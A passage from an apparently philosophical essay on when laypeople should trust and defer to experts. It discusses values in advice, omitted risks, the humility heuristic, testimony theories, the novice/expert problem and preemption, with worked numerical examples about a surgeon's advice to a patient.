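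His main example, adapted from a clinical case, is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread. She accepts everything her doctor tells her about the disease and the possible treatments. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will bring months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. She may reasonably think the doctor has underestimated how much the job matters to her, or has considered only the medical risks. She can then doubt the recommendation without doubting any of the medical facts.

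The patient in the earlier example could be in the same position. After the 90% adviser's "yes", the operation was worth 6.25. If the weeks of recovery would also make the patient lose a job, and that loss counts as 8, the operation is worth −1.75. The surgeon's advice may then be wrong because of a fact the patient already knew, even if the surgeon's medical knowledge is perfect.

Bennett requires the listener to have reason to believe that the expert has good reason to think the recommendation fits the listener's values. The expert need not share those values. A doctor who would personally accept any amount of discomfort for a lower risk can still advise a patient well by finding out what she cares about. Seeing that the recommendation happens to fit is not enough, because a listener who could see that would have worked out the answer alone and would not be trusting the expert.

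Medical credentials are poor evidence on this point, since someone can know everything about an epidemic and very little about the risks that dying patients prefer to take. In a society divided by education, agreement among experts can even count against their recommendations, because outsiders may take it as a sign that the experts share a way of life and understand only people like themselves. Bennett gives three examples from the Covid-19 pandemic of people who believe the scientists but doubt their advice. One thinks the advice gives too little weight to liberty. Another shares the experts' aim of protecting the health service but expects economic damage to harm it more than extra hospital admissions would. A third belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that a policy of working from home was designed for people with office jobs.

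Even the experts' factual claims may partly depend on values. Bennett accepts that epidemiologists sometimes have to choose whether to risk overestimating or underestimating infections. But someone can agree with their choice and still reject the policy that other officials base on the model.

These cases support the claim that knowing a subject is not enough to give good advice about what to do. They don't show that an adviser must be omniscient, because the listener often has the missing facts and can supply them, as when a patient tells a surgeon about a new job. The problem is harder when the patient knows a relevant fact but sees no reason to mention it, as with the grapefruit juice.

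### The cost of what the source leaves out

Suppose the patient has heard "yes", and the operation is worth 6.25 on the facts the surgeon has considered. The patient also takes a medicine that may interact with the anaesthetic, which the surgeon has not thought of. An interaction would lower the operation's value by 100, so if its probability is q, the operation is worth 6.25 − 100q. The break-even point is a probability of 6.25%. The patient should still have the operation if the probability is 5%, when it is worth 1.25, but should decline if the probability is 10%, when it is worth −3.75.

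The surgeon is equally ignorant of the interaction in both cases, so ignorance alone doesn't make the advice bad. The patient needs a bound on the expected loss from everything the surgeon has left out. The advice is worth following if that loss is smaller than the operation's advantage over the patient's next-best option. Omitted benefits count too, as do omitted facts about the alternative. For example, if the patient would need the same anaesthetic next month for something else, and could suffer the interaction only once, declining the operation would avoid a loss of much less than 100.

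The strongest version of the case for omniscience is that these losses add up. Suppose the surgeon has overlooked 20 possible complications, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 100. The expected loss from each is only 0.5, so a surgeon might reasonably ignore any one of them. Together, though, their expected loss is 10, which is more than the operation is worth. So it isn't enough to show that each neglected fact is unlikely to matter.

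The size of the possible loss matters just as much. If the worst outcome is a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the patient can tolerate a chance of only 1 in 1,600. If there is no limit to the loss, no definite probability is low enough. The demand that a source know nearly everything is therefore much more plausible for choices that could end in catastrophe than for choosing a wedding venue.

Some of the appeal of omniscience comes from judging advice by all the facts rather than by the available evidence. Björnsson and Finlay (2023) observe in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* that the action that is best on the evidence is often not the one that is best on all the facts. Philosophers disagree about which of the two a person ought to do. Kawall calls the action that is best on all the facts "right" and the one that is best on the evidence "justified". In a separate paper, *Virtue Theory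 and Ideal Observers*, he argues that even a virtuous person can act badly through lack of knowledge, which is why he defines right action by the verdict of a fully informed observer.

A patient deciding whether to defer needs only to make a justified choice, and a bound on the loss is enough for that. If good advice had to be right in Kawall's sense, the 90% adviser would fail even with no interaction, because a quarter of the patients who hear "yes" don't have the disease.

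### Who can supply the bound

The surgeon seems badly placed to say how much harm the omitted facts might do. That apparently requires knowing what they are, and a surgeon who knew that would not have omitted them. A second expert, such as a pharmacist, can check for interactions between medicines, but there will be facts that neither of them has considered. If the patient needs a third expert to vouch for the first two, and so on, the demand for omniscience returns.

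This regress depends on the false assumption that putting a bound on the loss requires a list of its causes. An insurer can estimate how much it will pay out for house fires without knowing which houses will burn or why. Similarly, a hospital can count how often patients come to serious harm after an operation, and the count includes harm from causes nobody had considered. If the chance of a loss of 100 were 6.25% or more, a run of 47 patients without such a loss would have a probability of less than 5%. Such a run is therefore fair evidence that the chance is below the break-even point, whatever might have caused the loss.

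The method does not always work. By the same calculation, a loss of 10,000 requires a run of about 4,800 patients. The earlier patients must also resemble this one. If none of them took the medicine, their recoveries are not evidence about the interaction. When no one has faced the choice before, there are no earlier cases to count. The critics' argument still largely holds there, because someone has to think of the dangers in advance.

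A patient can also reduce the loss without knowing its probability. Suppose the surgeon can begin with a small dose and stop at the first bad sign, so that an interaction means a loss of 20 instead of 100. At a 10% chance of interaction, the operation is then worth 4.25 instead of −3.75. An adviser therefore needs to know less when people can reverse a decision or take it in stages.

Asking a question is often easier still. If the surgeon asks what medicines the patient takes, and the answer settles whether there will be an interaction, the patient can decline the operation if there will be one and go ahead otherwise. At a 10% chance of interaction, the choice is then worth about 5.6, or nine tenths of the 6.25 that the operation seemed to be worth. The surgeon can routinely ask every patient this question without knowing which answers will matter. But somebody had to discover that medicines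 can interact with anaesthetics before the question could become routine, so a checklist protects patients only against the kinds of danger that someone has already found.

### Advisers who admit what they don't know

A patient with no such record or checklist to go on may still learn something from how the adviser behaves at the edge of their knowledge. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, defends the rule of thumb that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. In his notation, Tp means that the adviser asserts p, and Hq means that the adviser admits to not knowing whether q is true. The rule is then:

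P(p | Tp & Hq) > P(p | Tp)

Learning that an adviser has admitted ignorance about one question should make a listener more confident in what the adviser asserts about another. In one of Skipper's examples, a foreign minister tells a press conference that the government doesn't know whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, then says that a proposed policy would have a certain effect. The admission makes it slightly less likely that the minister is bluffing about the policy.

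Skipper proves that the rule holds whenever three conditions are met. He thinks they usually are, but gives an exception to each:

- If p is false, an adviser who has admitted ignorance about q is less likely to assert p: P(Tp | ~p & Hq) < P(Tp | ~p). This may fail for a lover of nineteenth-century technology who readily admits to not knowing who is president of Switzerland but would be ashamed not to know who invented the light bulb.
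- The admission is not evidence against p: P(p | Hq) ≥ P(p). This fails if the adviser would probably have heard that q was true, had p been true.
- The admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p: P(Tp | Hq) ≥ P(Tp). This fails for a friend who says that Paris is the capital of France but doesn't know the capital of Italy. The combination is so odd that the friend may be confused or insincere.

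The first condition matters most, as the patient's example can show. Suppose the patient is 50% confident that the adviser is the 90% expert and otherwise thinks the adviser is a coin-flipper. The patient asks a hard question on another subject, which experts admit they can't answer 80% of the time and coin-flippers 20% of the time. If the adviser admits ignorance, the patient should become 80% confident that this is the expert. A "yes" about the disease then raises the patient's credence that they have it to 60%, compared with 44% without the admission. The third condition fails here, because experts say "yes" to these patients less often than coin-flippers do. The rule still holds, since Skipper's conditions are sufficient but not all necessary. He proves that the rule must fail only when all three conditions fail.

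Skipper applies the rule to experts who stray outside their field. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, but researchers who tested the treatments found no such benefits. Someone who trusts a source only within its field needs to know when it has left that field. If an expert has previously declined to answer questions outside their subject, the listener has some reason to think the expert is staying within it now.

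Skipper acknowledges that the rule has limits. It doesn't cover hedged claims such as "I suspect so, but I might be wrong", which usually give a listener less reason for belief than a plain assertion. It also gives no measure of how much more confident the listener should be. The effect may be tiny when the two questions are far apart, as when a physicist's doubts about the shape of the universe support a claim about child development. The effect in the patient's example is large because of the 80% and 20% figures, which a real patient would have to learn from somewhere. An adviser who knows the rule could also win trust on an important question by confessing ignorance on unimportant ones.

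With those figures, the admission makes the operation worth about 4.0 instead of 1.6 after a "yes", so the patient can tolerate a 4% chance of the interaction instead of 1.6%. But the patient still doesn't learn from it whether the chance is above or below 4%. An admission helps more directly when it concerns the danger itself. A surgeon who says "I don't know how your medicine behaves under this anaesthetic" gives the patient a question to ask a pharmacist. An equally honest surgeon may never have thought about the medicine, and so would not know to mention it.

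## The view that trust needs evidence the layperson can judge

An adviser's admission of ignorance helps a patient only if the patient knows that experts admit ignorance more often than quacks do. Other signs of a good adviser, such as a diploma or a long record of success, also help only people who know how to interpret them. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs evidence like this before trusting a speaker, and about whether a layperson could gather enough of it.

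### Trust by default

Reductionists think that listeners need positive reasons to trust what they are told, and that these, like any other reasons, must come from what the listeners have seen, remember or can infer. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people should believe reports to the extent that they have found such reports to match the facts.

Anti-reductionists hold that listeners may trust a speaker without evidence unless they have a reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes a modern version defended by Tyler Burge, who holds that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, and that this entitlement does not rest on experience. According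 to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady regards testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. Nobody can show that memory is reliable without relying on memory, and an anti-reductionist can say that demanding independent proof of testimony's reliability is as unreasonable as demanding it of memory's.

The best argument for trust by default is that people can check so little. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, sets it out in four steps before attacking the second:

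1. People often gain knowledge from what others tell them.
2. Hearers generally cannot get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. People can therefore gain this knowledge only if they have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

The second step is plausible because people rely on testimony even when they check it. Someone who wanted to find out whether others tell the truth about geography could travel to a few cities, but would probably find them with a map somebody else made. Coady and others doubt that anyone, child or adult, has seen enough at first hand to infer that testimony is reliable.

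Goldman is not sure that the evidence is so thin. Adults talk to small children mostly about things that both can see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. A child who can follow an adult's gaze can notice that speakers usually talk about what they are in a position to know. But Goldman does not insist on this, and even if he is right, the child learns only that people can describe what is in front of them.

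### Fricker's answer

Fricker concedes that nobody can confirm the reliability of testimony as a whole. Children have to trust people to learn a language, so no adult can set aside everything they learned from others. But she argues that a hearer needs to know only that this speaker is trustworthy in saying this thing now, and may use anything they already know to judge that, including what other people have taught them.

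Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy on an occasion if the speaker is sincere and competent. A speaker is competent about a claim if the claim would be true if the speaker sincerely asserted it. Fricker words this condition so that it describes the speaker. Someone who can see that it is raining knows that anybody who says so is right, but learns nothing from this about whether to believe that person tomorrow.

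Fricker also distinguishes a right to trust, under which the hearer would not have to assess the speaker at all, from a default assumption, which is what the hearer should conclude if an assessment turns up nothing suspicious. She thinks hearers should always be assessing speakers, though not necessarily consciously, and that "she seemed perfectly normal" can be a good enough defence of a belief. Sincerity is the default on every subject, but competence is the default only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work and what they had for breakfast.

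A doctor's diagnosis is not on that list, so on Fricker's account, a patient who knows nothing about a doctor's abilities may assume that the doctor is sincere, but not that the doctor is right. Her account is therefore most demanding in the cases where people most need advice. She adds that people are less willing to believe a speaker without checking credentials when a mistake would have serious consequences.

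Fricker argues against blanket trust on the grounds that false statements are quite common on some subjects, so someone's saying a thing is not in itself a good reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people overestimate how common false testimony is, because they notice and remember errors but barely register the far more numerous statements that turn out true. This is a good defence of trusting strangers about directions, but it is weaker for subjects on which errors don't come to light, because the hearer then has no count of either true or false statements.

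Fricker's own account is most open to doubt where it relies on hearers to notice insincerity. In 1994 she wrote that a speaker's manner very often betrays a lie, because few people are expert deceivers. In her later paper *Unreliable Testimony*, she describes the experimental findings on detecting lies from behaviour as generally pessimistic. She argues that these experiments don't show that people fail in everyday life, where they can also use what they know about the speaker and the situation. If so, hearers rely heavily on background knowledge, and a patient meeting a surgeon for the first time may have little of it.

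Whichever side is right, evidence about the speaker can outweigh the listener's starting point. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with their eyes closed and hears someone describe the passing traffic. The driver may be justified in believing the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Default trust also doesn't help a listener choose between two experts who contradict each other, because it entitles the listener to believe each of them.

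### Two experts who disagree

Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two such experts. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a field than most people do and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice has no opinions about the field, or none firm enough to judge the experts by. Jurors are in a similar position when two eyewitnesses disagree. They didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice judge experts.

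The novice can first listen to the experts' arguments. Only someone in the field can tell whether many of the premises are true, and Goldman calls such premises esoteric. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

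Next, the novice can find out how many other experts agree with each side. How much this helps depends on how those experts reached their opinions. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and every adviser is right 70% of the time about such claims. Advisers are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one adviser's answer doesn't change the probability of another's. Each independent "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Three of them give odds of 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. If two of the three advisers only repeat the first one's answer, the probability stays at 70%.

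| Who says "yes" | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% |
| Two independent advisers | 84% |
| Three independent advisers | 93% |
| One adviser, and two who each copy the first half the time | 80% |
| One adviser, and two who always copy the first | 70% |

Goldman's examples of copying are a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that many people repeat but few have checked. Such copying can make the majority view the less likely one. Suppose a guru and nine followers say a claim is true, and two independent advisers say it is false. If the guru and the two advisers are each right 70% of the time, the claim has only a 30% chance of being true. A novice who took all twelve to be independent would be more than 99% confident that the claim was true.

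Yet advisers who influence one another can still add evidence. Suppose a second doctor reads the first one's report and endorses it 90% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is right by 2.25, nearly as much as an independent opinion would. So a novice should ask whether the second doctor would have objected to a mistake. Doctors who have never met can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same faulty textbook.

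Levy argues that a novice cannot answer such questions about a scientific field. Scientists have to rely on colleagues whose work they cannot repeat, and the right amount of reliance differs between fields. Climate contrarians often accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. Rebutting that charge requires knowing how climate scientists form their opinions and when they would dissent.

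Credentials are the third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners give degrees to students who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims the examiners consider fundamental. A degree in astrology would therefore show that other astrologers approve of the holder. Credentials also don't help a novice choose between two sides that both have them. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who was a willing ally of campaigners against mainstream science. The novice could ask a higher authority to rate the experts, but would then have to decide which authority to trust.

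Fourth, the novice can look for interests and biases. If a surgeon is paid for each operation and always recommends one, the novice has a reason to doubt the advice. In public disputes, each side usually accuses the other of such motives. Levy points out that climate scientists need grants and want prestige, though he does not think they are as compromised as industry lobbyists. A novice who is seriously in doubt may be unable to tell how far these incentives distort the scientists' work.

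Track records, the last kind, seem the most promising, because a layperson can sometimes see whether an expert succeeded without understanding how. Someone who knows nothing about engines can tell that the car now starts. But when a mechanic replaces the brake pads, the owner can tell only that the new ones were fitted properly, not that the old ones needed replacing. Sometimes even experts cannot agree on what happened. Levy cites research attributing more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, and other research finding that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Experts who disagree about the effects of recessions can hardly agree, for a novice's benefit, on which past predictions about the harm of lockdowns were right. A good record on questions with known answers may also be a poor guide to how reliable an expert is on questions that are still open.

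### Whether to give up on choosing

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. He starts from epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field relies on their own assessment of the evidence to settle questions in another. For example, a virologist might pronounce on whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Such judgments are usually less reliable than those of experts in the relevant field. Levy argues that a novice who applies Goldman's tests to a lasting dispute is doing the same thing with even less knowledge, because each test requires a judgment that only an expert can make well.

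He accepts that people use the tests and can gain knowledge from them, but he thinks the tests only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, just as someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its fellows. The second person may check credentials just as carefully and still end up with false beliefs about the climate. The fault is then in the sources they started with, and reminding them to check credentials won't correct it.

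This is a problem for Fricker as well as Goldman. She allows hearers to judge a speaker by what they already believe, which works well if those beliefs are mostly true. But two people with different beliefs could each follow her advice and trust opposite experts. Fricker could reply that people can only judge by what they already believe. That may be true, but it gives neither person a way to discover that their initial beliefs were wrong.

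Levy's argument is less convincing as a reason for ordinary patients to ignore the tests. A sign that experts show more often than quacks do can be useful even if it does not settle the matter. In the earlier example, a patient had to be more than 25% confident that the adviser was an expert and not a coin-flipper before acting on a "yes". Suppose the patient is 20% confident, and then learns that the adviser has a certificate held by 60% of experts and 40% of coin-flippers. The patient's confidence rises to 27%, just enough to make the advice worth following.

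If coin-flippers can get the certificate as easily as experts, the patient's confidence stays at 20%. This is roughly the situation in Levy's main cases, where well-funded groups have worked to make unreliable claims look like good science. He also points out that disputes with clear, public track records tend not to last, so the tests are least useful in the disputes that do. A patient choosing between two local surgeons may not face anyone trying so hard to imitate an expert.

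Levy would rather change the signs of expertise than train novices to read them. When people began to move freely between cities, buyers could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation, and societies developed substitutes such as trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. But someone has to decide who the real experts are, and Levy acknowledges that governments, companies or individuals with that power would be tempted to abuse it. An institution can at least compare thousands of cases and employ specialists to examine them, which a single patient cannot do.

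### How trust in experts could emerge

Both Goldman and Levy begin with people who already have a reputation for expertise. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) offer a computer model of how such reputations might arise from experience. Their model adapts one by Jeffrey Barrett, Brian Skyrms and Aydin Mohseni, in which agents learn whom to consult by trial and error.

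Douven and Kriegeskorte took their data from an existing study in which 376 Americans judged the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. One claim was that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Each simulated agent gives the answers of one of these people. Each agent also has an urn that starts with one ball for every agent, including itself.

In each round, every agent does the following:

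1. It picks one of the claims at random.
2. It draws a ball from the urn and looks up the probability that the agent named on the ball gave to that claim.
3. It learns whether the claim is true, and compares the Brier scores (squared errors) of the two answers.
4. It adds a ball naming the other agent if that agent's answer was better. Otherwise, it adds a ball naming itself.

Suppose an agent gave a true claim a probability of 60% and draws the name of another agent that gave it 90%. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, so the second agent gets another ball and becomes slightly more likely to be drawn again. No agent keeps a record of past scores or reasons about who is reliable.

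The best-informed agents nevertheless became the most consulted. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and how many of the 1,200 claims it classified correctly rose to about 0.81. The correlation with its average Brier score reached about −0.53, which means that agents with better scores tended to be consulted more, since lower Brier scores are better. The gap in consultations between the five best and five worst agents kept widening.

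In a second version, the agents pooled their urns at the start of each round and drew from the common stock. Douven and Kriegeskorte compare this to public signs of reputation such as leaderboards and citation indexes. In 1,000 simulations of each version, pooling led agents to the better informants faster and more accurately. The differences in correlation were not large, but they were very consistent across simulations.

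Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that agents scored better than they would have alone, but their measure makes deference look better than it is. In each round, the program credits an agent with the better of the two answers after the truth is known, so consulting someone could never lower an agent's score, even if it chose informants at random. A patient who defers to a surgeon has to do so before knowing whether the surgeon is right.

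The measured benefit was greatest early on and then shrank somewhat. Douven and Kriegeskorte attribute the decline to agents who keep consulting informants that once did better by luck. Another likely reason is that agents keep adding balls with their own names, and an agent that draws its own name gains nothing from the consultation.

The model's most important assumption is that the truth comes out after every consultation. It therefore describes well how people might learn whom to ask about quiz questions or tomorrow's weather. It is much less useful for an operation when nobody can later establish whether it was necessary, because the patient would not know which ball to add. The model also assumes that the simulated agents answer honestly and that consulting them is free.

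The same assumption prevents Goldman's problem of rumours from arising in the pooled urns. Each new ball enters the common stock only after an agent has compared two answers with the truth, so every ball beyond the initial ones represents a separate check. Real reputations also grow when people repeat praise they have heard or cite a paper because others cite it, so a novice who sees only the final count cannot tell how many people checked.

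Douven and Kriegeskorte say their aim is purely descriptive, and they leave open when the resulting trust is justified. Their results show that, where answers are eventually revealed, laypeople could come to rely on the right experts without being able to follow an expert's argument or assess a credential. This doesn't refute Levy, whose novices disagree about what the record shows and so have no agreed answers to learn from.

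## Whether expert advice should replace one's own judgement or be added to it

Suppose a patient has good reason to trust a doctor, but the doctor's diagnosis conflicts with the patient's own impression. The patient could set that impression aside and believe the doctor, or treat the diagnosis as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. Philosophers call the first policy preemption and the second the total evidence view. Both usually lead the patient to accept the diagnosis, but they differ over what to do when the doctor says something absurd and how confident to be when the doctor says something sensible.

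### From obeying an authority to believing one

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain practical authority, such as a government's authority over what people do. According to Craig, in *Raz and His Critics*, Raz held that a directive gives people both an ordinary reason to do as the authority directs and a reason to leave some competing considerations out of the decision. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may be in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that against the law.

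Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She holds that when an authority believes something, that gives other people a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces their own reasons on the matter. A listener should treat someone as an authority if the listener judges, after an honest effort to get at the truth, that believing that person is more likely to lead to true beliefs than working things out alone. Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, on this view, the listener is still aware of the replaced reasons but should not use them.

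Belief differs from obedience because a soldier can obey an order while thinking it foolish, but nobody can believe a diagnosis while thinking it wrong. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, also points out that Zagzebski's first examples are about trusting someone else's way of forming beliefs more than one's own, not about expert testimony. Her case for preemption therefore depends heavily on whether it leads to more true beliefs.

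### The track-record argument

Raz argued for preemption by comparing how often people go wrong with and without it, and Zagzebski adopted his argument. The argument starts with a listener who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than the listener does on some range of questions.

1. The listener forms an opinion on each question, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight wherever the two differ.
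2. Sometimes the extra weight changes the listener's mind. Where the listener ends up with the authority's answer, the listener's error rate falls to the authority's.
3. On the remaining questions, the listener still contradicts the authority and goes wrong as often as before.
4. The listener can therefore match the authority only by never overruling it.

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely beforehand. Their errors are independent, so the layperson does equally well on the questions the expert gets right and on those the expert gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions:

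| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 540 | 360 |
| Expert wrong | 60 | 40 |

The expert and the layperson disagree on 420 questions, and the expert is right about 360 of them. If the layperson overrules the expert in a random quarter of the disagreements, they lose 90 correct answers and gain 15, so their total falls from 900 to 825. If they overrule the expert in every disagreement, it falls to 600.

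Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time. If they cannot tell when red is coming, they are right only 62.5% of the time, because three quarters of their green predictions come true but only a quarter of their red ones.

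Lackey replies that this argument shows at most that people should always follow the expert, which they can do without preemption. A layperson could weigh all the reasons and always give the expert's opinion more weight than all the others combined.

### What a less reliable opinion can add

In the example, the expert's answer alone has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Agreement from the layperson multiplies those odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), making the answer about 93% likely to be right, and disagreement divides them by 1.5, making it about 86% likely. The expert's answer is the more likely one either way. A layperson who adds their own opinion to the expert's therefore gets the same 900 questions right as one who replaces it, so the number of correct answers can't show which policy is better.

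The difference in confidence matters when a decision depends on it. Suppose the expert says "yes" to 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have the disease. Each patient also has an independent impression that is right 60% of the time. As before, an operation is worth 10 to a patient with the disease, and declining it is worth 0. The table shows the average value per patient for different losses from a needless operation.

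| Loss if there is no disease | Credence needed to operate | Replacing one's own opinion | Adding it, if it is independent | Adding it, if the expert has already used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 89% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 91% | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 150 | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss is 80, patients who replace their own opinion with the expert's are 90% confident, and all have the operation. Those who add the expert's opinion to their own have it only if the two agree. This spares 60 healthy patients a needless operation, which outweighs the harm of leaving 360 sick patients untreated. When the loss is 100, patients who replace their own opinion all decline, while those who add the expert's still benefit from having the operation when the two opinions agree. In the first and last rows, confidence levels of 86%, 90% and 93% all lead to the same choice.

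In the last column, the patient's impression comes entirely from symptoms the doctor has already considered. Suppose 58% of the patients still think they have the disease, but are no more likely to have it than the others. Patients who move to 93% or 86% are then counting the same evidence twice, and do worse than if they had deferred.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, bases his defence of preemption on cases like this. One of his examples is Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein's physics conflicts with her everyday experience of events being simultaneous. Einstein had that experience too, and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara lets it pull her away from his view, her opinion will probably become less rational. Grundmann concludes that Einstein's opinion should replace her own reasons, provided that she has no reason to believe any of the following:

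- She has relevant evidence that he hasn't considered.
- His opinion depends on matters outside his field.
- The same evidence could rationally support more than one answer.

Grundmann thinks laypeople usually meet these conditions. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, is less sure, because experts are not omniscient and may have missed something. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor said "Nonsense!", gave him a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński complied. Jäger suspects that he had good reasons the instructor didn't know about. But the instructor knew the route by heart, so Bocheński may still have been right to defer. Ideally he would have stated his reasons first. Once the instructor had properly taken them into account, Bocheński could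 have deferred without losing anything.

Jäger also questions whether counting shared evidence is always a mistake. Learning that an expert has drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence can show that one's own reasoning was good. Two people who add up a bill and get the same total have better grounds for confidence than either would alone, because either could have made a mistake. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), he had argued that preemption is especially problematic when people agree with an expert, since they would have to set aside their own reasons just when the expert had confirmed their conclusion.

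All these figures depend on the layperson knowing that the expert is 90% reliable. A layperson who is only 25% confident of this, and otherwise suspects that the adviser is right only half the time, should trust the adviser no more than their own opinion, so a disagreement leaves the two answers equally likely. Grundmann accepts that when the evidence of expertise is weak, the adviser's opinion may only partly undermine the listener's reasons.

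The philosopher Arnon Keren defends preemption differently, arguing that trusting a speaker means not guarding against their errors, and that someone who still weighs their own reasons is guarding against them. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can trust a speaker while still guarding somewhat against error. Keren's argument also leaves open whether it is wise to trust a speaker so completely.

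### When an authority says something outrageous

Preemption seems to leave people with no grounds for rejecting an absurd claim from a trusted source. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. Lackey gives the example of a pastor who tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. If the churchgoer regards the pastor as a moral authority, then under preemption the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's own evidence, including what they know about actual men and women, so it would be rational to believe the pastor.

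Lackey adds that the churchgoer could not notice the absurdity, because the claim is absurd only in light of the evidence that the pastor's word has replaced. Later evidence couldn't correct the mistake either. A churchgoer who lost faith in the pastor might also have little other evidence to rely on, having had no need to look for it or think about it.

The total evidence view avoids these problems because outrageous claims start with a very low probability. If a patient thinks a claim has a 0.1% chance of being true, a "yes" from a source that is right 90% of the time raises that chance to only about 0.9%.

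Zagzebski replies that people can stop treating someone as an authority. The patient is more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to health, so the patient should stop believing that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey objects that the patient is then weighing the doctor's advice against their own evidence, as the total evidence view recommends.

Grundmann also rejects Zagzebski's reply, even though he defends preemption. He compares the patient to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. Their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red. It also can't show that the report about the light was wrong, however vivid the colour is. Grundmann argues that, in the same way, once an expert's opinion has replaced people's own reasons, they can't use those reasons to discredit the expert.

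Grundmann argues that an expert's opinion replaces only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's domain, which he defines partly by the methods the expert uses. A patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's claim that they feel none, because the doctor has no access to the patient's introspection. Laypeople can also use logic, knowledge from other fields, and evidence about what other experts think. A patient who is prescribed 4,000 pills can reject the prescription because they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. Grundmann adds that people can still notice absurdity, since a claim can still seem false after they set aside their reasons against it, just as a visual illusion persists when they know it is one.

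Grundmann discusses eight outrageous claims and finds that laypeople can reject six of them in these ways. He accepts that believing the other two, the doctor's claim about the pills and the pastor's claim, would be rational for a listener who lives in an isolated community and has no access to other experts' opinions.

This is a serious drawback, but Grundmann points out that outrageous claims are sometimes true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because they think the odds are equal. But the first choice is right only a third of the time, so switching wins two thirds of the time. Someone who rejected every expert claim that seemed obviously false would usually lose this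 game. People's sense of absurdity can be useful evidence on some subjects, such as how many pills to take, and misleading on others.

### When overruling an expert helps

Lackey argues that laypeople could do better than the expert if they followed the expert except when they are certain, or know, that the expert is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. He also thinks they are rarely in a position to know that an expert is wrong.

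Whether Lackey's policy works depends on how well the layperson identifies the expert's mistakes. The 90% expert makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers. If the layperson overrules 30 answers, chosen no better than chance, only three of them will be mistakes, and the number of correct answers will fall from 900 to 876. If 20 of the 30 are mistakes, the number will rise to 910. Overruling helps only if the expert is wrong in more than half of the chosen cases.

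The expert's right answers outnumber the wrong ones by nine to one, so to justify overruling the expert, the layperson needs a warning sign that is more than nine times as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. Disagreement is far too weak a sign, because the layperson disagrees with 60% of the expert's wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

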